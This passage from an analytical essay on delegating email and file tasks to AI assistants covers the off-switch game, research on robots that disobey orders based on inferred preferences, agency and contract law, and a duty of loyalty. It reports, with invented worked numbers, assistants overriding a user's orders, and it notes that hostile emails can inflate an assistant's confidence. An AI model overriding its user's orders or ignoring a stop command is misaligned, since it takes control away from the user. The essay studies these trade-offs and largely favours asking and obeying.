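This depends on her answering well. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 2.8 − 4.6e, so it is better than accepting at once only when e is below about 39%. If the assistant is 95% sure that she wants to go, asking is better only when e is below about 7%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

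*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. Approval fatigue doesn't fit that assumption, since most testers in Anthropic's study approved a clearly dangerous command. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and calls the original assumptions typically unrealistic.

False confidence is a more serious problem for mail assistants. As the assistant becomes more certain, it gains less by asking, even if its certainty comes from a hostile email or a misleading history of clicks. Developers can't solve this by making it doubt everything, because it would then ask too often or fail to choose useful actions. Today's language models also aren't built to calculate a user's expected benefit in this way. The game describes well how an assistant should treat its user's decisions, but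 an approval rule in ordinary software is safer because it applies however confident the model is.

### When obedience costs the user

People sometimes give orders that don't serve their own purposes. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that infers a person's preferences from their orders and may then disobey. They proved that, with a correct model of the person, the best such robot does better than an obedient one unless the person always gives the best order.

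In simulations, a robot whose model of a person's preferences left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than the one that simply followed orders.

An example with invented numbers shows both effects. The woman tells her assistant to keep or archive each of 100 messages, and 10 of her orders are slips. An assistant with a good model spots 8 of the slips but also mistakes 2 correct orders for slips. A second assistant does the same, but its model ignores deadlines, so it also rejects her orders to keep 12 routine-looking bulletins that need an answer by Friday.

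| What the assistant does | Messages handled correctly | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | 90 | 0 |
| Overrides apparent slips, with a good model | 96 | 0 |
| Overrides apparent slips, ignoring deadlines | 84 | 0 |
| Asks about apparent slips, with a good model | 98 | 10 |
| Asks about apparent slips, ignoring deadlines | 98 | 22 |

The last two rows add to the choice that Milli and colleagues studied, and they assume she answers every question correctly. If the assistant asks instead of overriding her, a poor model leads to 12 extra questions but no extra mistakes. Asking her seems the best way to use an inferred preference that conflicts with an order.

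Milli and colleagues suggest another protection, an initial period of obedience. The robot follows a number of orders, ten in their experiment, and checks whether its model can explain them. If it can't, the robot keeps obeying. Likewise, an assistant that finds many of its user's orders strange should conclude that it has misunderstood her before it concludes that she is careless. In general, they advise erring on the side of obedience for now.

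Their model treats all orders alike, but an assistant that handles mail and files should be free to question an order to act and should immediately obey an order to stop. If a user orders a deletion that looks like a mistake, the assistant usually does little harm by pausing to ask. If she orders it to stop deleting and it decides that she doesn't mean it, she may lose the files.

### When an assistant's email binds its user

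These calculations include only the user's gains and losses. If the woman's assistant tells the plumber that €400 on Thursday is fine, he may turn down other work. Whether she then owes him anything is a legal question that doesn't depend only on whether she saw the message.

The law of agency determines how much authority a human assistant has. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal (the person represented) gives the agent expressly or by implication, from ostensible (or apparent) authority. Ostensible authority exists when the principal's words or conduct lead someone else to believe reasonably that the agent has authority, and that person relies on that belief. It can bind a principal who did not agree to the particular act.

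Implied authority covers details that the principal left open. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of an employer who asks an assistant to arrange a delivery, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150 over others that charge $100 and $75. Whether the assistant had authority to do this depends on what the assistant reasonably understood at the time. The instruction "Reply to the plumber" also leaves details open.

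However, these rules don't apply directly to software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents can't be agents under common law. One difficulty is that a legal agent must agree to act under the principal's control, and *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software doesn't agree to anything.

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which 49 states have adopted, covers contracts made by "electronic agents", a term that includes much simpler programs than AI assistants. Under West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A program can also form a contract with a person. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents that carry out transactions can probably bind their users to contracts.

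Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* explains that the act applies only when both sides have agreed to deal electronically. A customer and a plumber who arrange everything by email have probably done so. If the woman lived in one of those states, she would be at real risk of owing him the money, as long as the same emails would have made a contract if she had typed them herself.

Under UETA, according to South and colleagues, a person who makes an error while dealing with an electronic agent may be able to escape the consequences if the system gave no reasonable way to correct it. That could protect the plumber if he mistyped his price to the user's assistant, but it doesn't clearly protect the user from her own assistant's error.

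The nearest real case that South and colleagues discuss involved Air Canada's chatbot. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot had given on its website. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible, because the chatbot was part of its digital infrastructure. The case concerned a company's statements to a customer, so it doesn't settle whether a private user is bound by a promise her assistant makes. But it suggests that "the software wrote it" is a poor defence against someone who reasonably relied on the message.

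A private user may be in a worse position than Air Canada in one respect. The airline's customer knew he was using its website, but the plumber receives an email from the woman's own address and has no reason to suspect that she didn't write it. A note that an assistant wrote the email and that she confirms all prices herself would make it harder for him to claim that he relied on the email. A delegation credential could give his software the same information in a form it could check.

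It is probably fairer for her to bear the loss than for the plumber to, because he had even less control over the assistant, and for the company that made it to compensate her if its product ignored her instructions. Holding her to a message she never saw may still seem harsh, particularly if the company decided not to ask her. Hijacked messages are a harder case, because a chief executive who receives an unexpected letter of resignation can easily check it before acting and so would have a weaker claim to have relied on it.

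### A duty of loyalty

An assistant can stay within its authority and still serve someone other than the user. If its company earns a commission on hotel bookings, the assistant might put a hotel's offer at the top of the morning summary. Credentials would not prevent this, because the user authorised the assistant to summarise her mail.

Lawyers and doctors have a fiduciary duty to put their clients' and patients' interests first. *AI loyalty* (2020) proposes assistants that do the same for their users. It suggests that such an assistant could be more loyal than a human professional, since it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. The software has neither, but the company behind it still has a financial interest in its own revenue.

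*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour on the developer, and derives standards for AI assistants from them. A developer would face a conflict of loyalty if it let measures of engagement or retention shape how the assistant treats users. It would then have to eliminate the conflict, neutralise it or stop the activity. It could breach its duties even if no user suffered harm.

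For a mail assistant, loyalty would bar the company from selling places in the summary. It would also make it questionable for the company to reduce approval requests only to keep people using the product. Candour would require the company to tell users about important changes, such as a connector gaining the power to send mail under permissions they granted months earlier.

Disclosing a company's interests lets users judge a single labelled hotel advertisement for themselves, but it works less well when an assistant ranks their messages. The user can't see how each message would have been placed without the company's interest. She would also have to keep the conflict in mind every morning, which is part of the work she wanted the assistant to take over.

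Enforcement is a more serious weakness. The hidden ranking that makes disclosure inadequate also makes disloyalty hard to prove, so regulators or auditors would need access to the measures the company uses to train and adjust the assistant. Loyalty to the user can also be unfair to other people. An assistant devoted only to the woman's interests might pass the plumber's quote to his competitors or use what her sister told her in confidence to win an argument, so the duty needs limits that protect the people who write to her.

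### Archiving, accepting and deleting

The proposals mostly agree about archiving a newsletter. The user can be an observer because she can return the message to her inbox. The assistant needs only a fixed tool, so Mitchell and colleagues' argument doesn't apply. A credential could list the senders whose mail the assistant may archive. Horvitz's rule lets the assistant archive without asking when it is confident enough, and it can safely learn from the user's corrections. Loyalty matters somewhat, since the assistant's provider might be tempted to leave its partners' newsletters in the inbox. The remaining weakness is that being an observer protects the user only if she reads the log in time.

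Accepting an invitation is harder because the same action can have different consequences. A child's birthday party and a €600 weekend course may arrive as identical calendar invitations. A credential can require a known sender and a free afternoon, which may be enough for the party if the user has said that her daughter can go to any of them. But it can't show that she wants to spend a weekend with the people on the course. The course might also commit her to paying, and her assistant's company might earn a commission on the booking. The assistant should therefore ask her before accepting anything that costs money or commits her own time, and the request should show the date, price and recipient. The off-switch game supports asking here as long as these requests are rare enough for her to read them.

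Exact limits help most with deleting old files. Files and folders have definite locations, so a credential can confine the assistant to one folder and let it move files to the trash but not erase them. Mitchell and colleagues' warning also applies most strongly here, because an assistant that writes its own deletion script can go beyond what anyone checked. Ordinary software should list the files to be deleted, and the user should approve that list, since Davidov's approval of a description didn't protect his wife's photographs.

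An assistant will rarely understand fully what files mean to their owner, so it shouldn't decide alone which ones are worthless. If a user tells it to delete everything in a folder called "Old" that contains the only copy of her lease, it should point this out before it acts. Liability and a duty of loyalty add much less protection, because even a perfectly loyal assistant can misread a folder, and compensation can't replace the only copy of a photograph.
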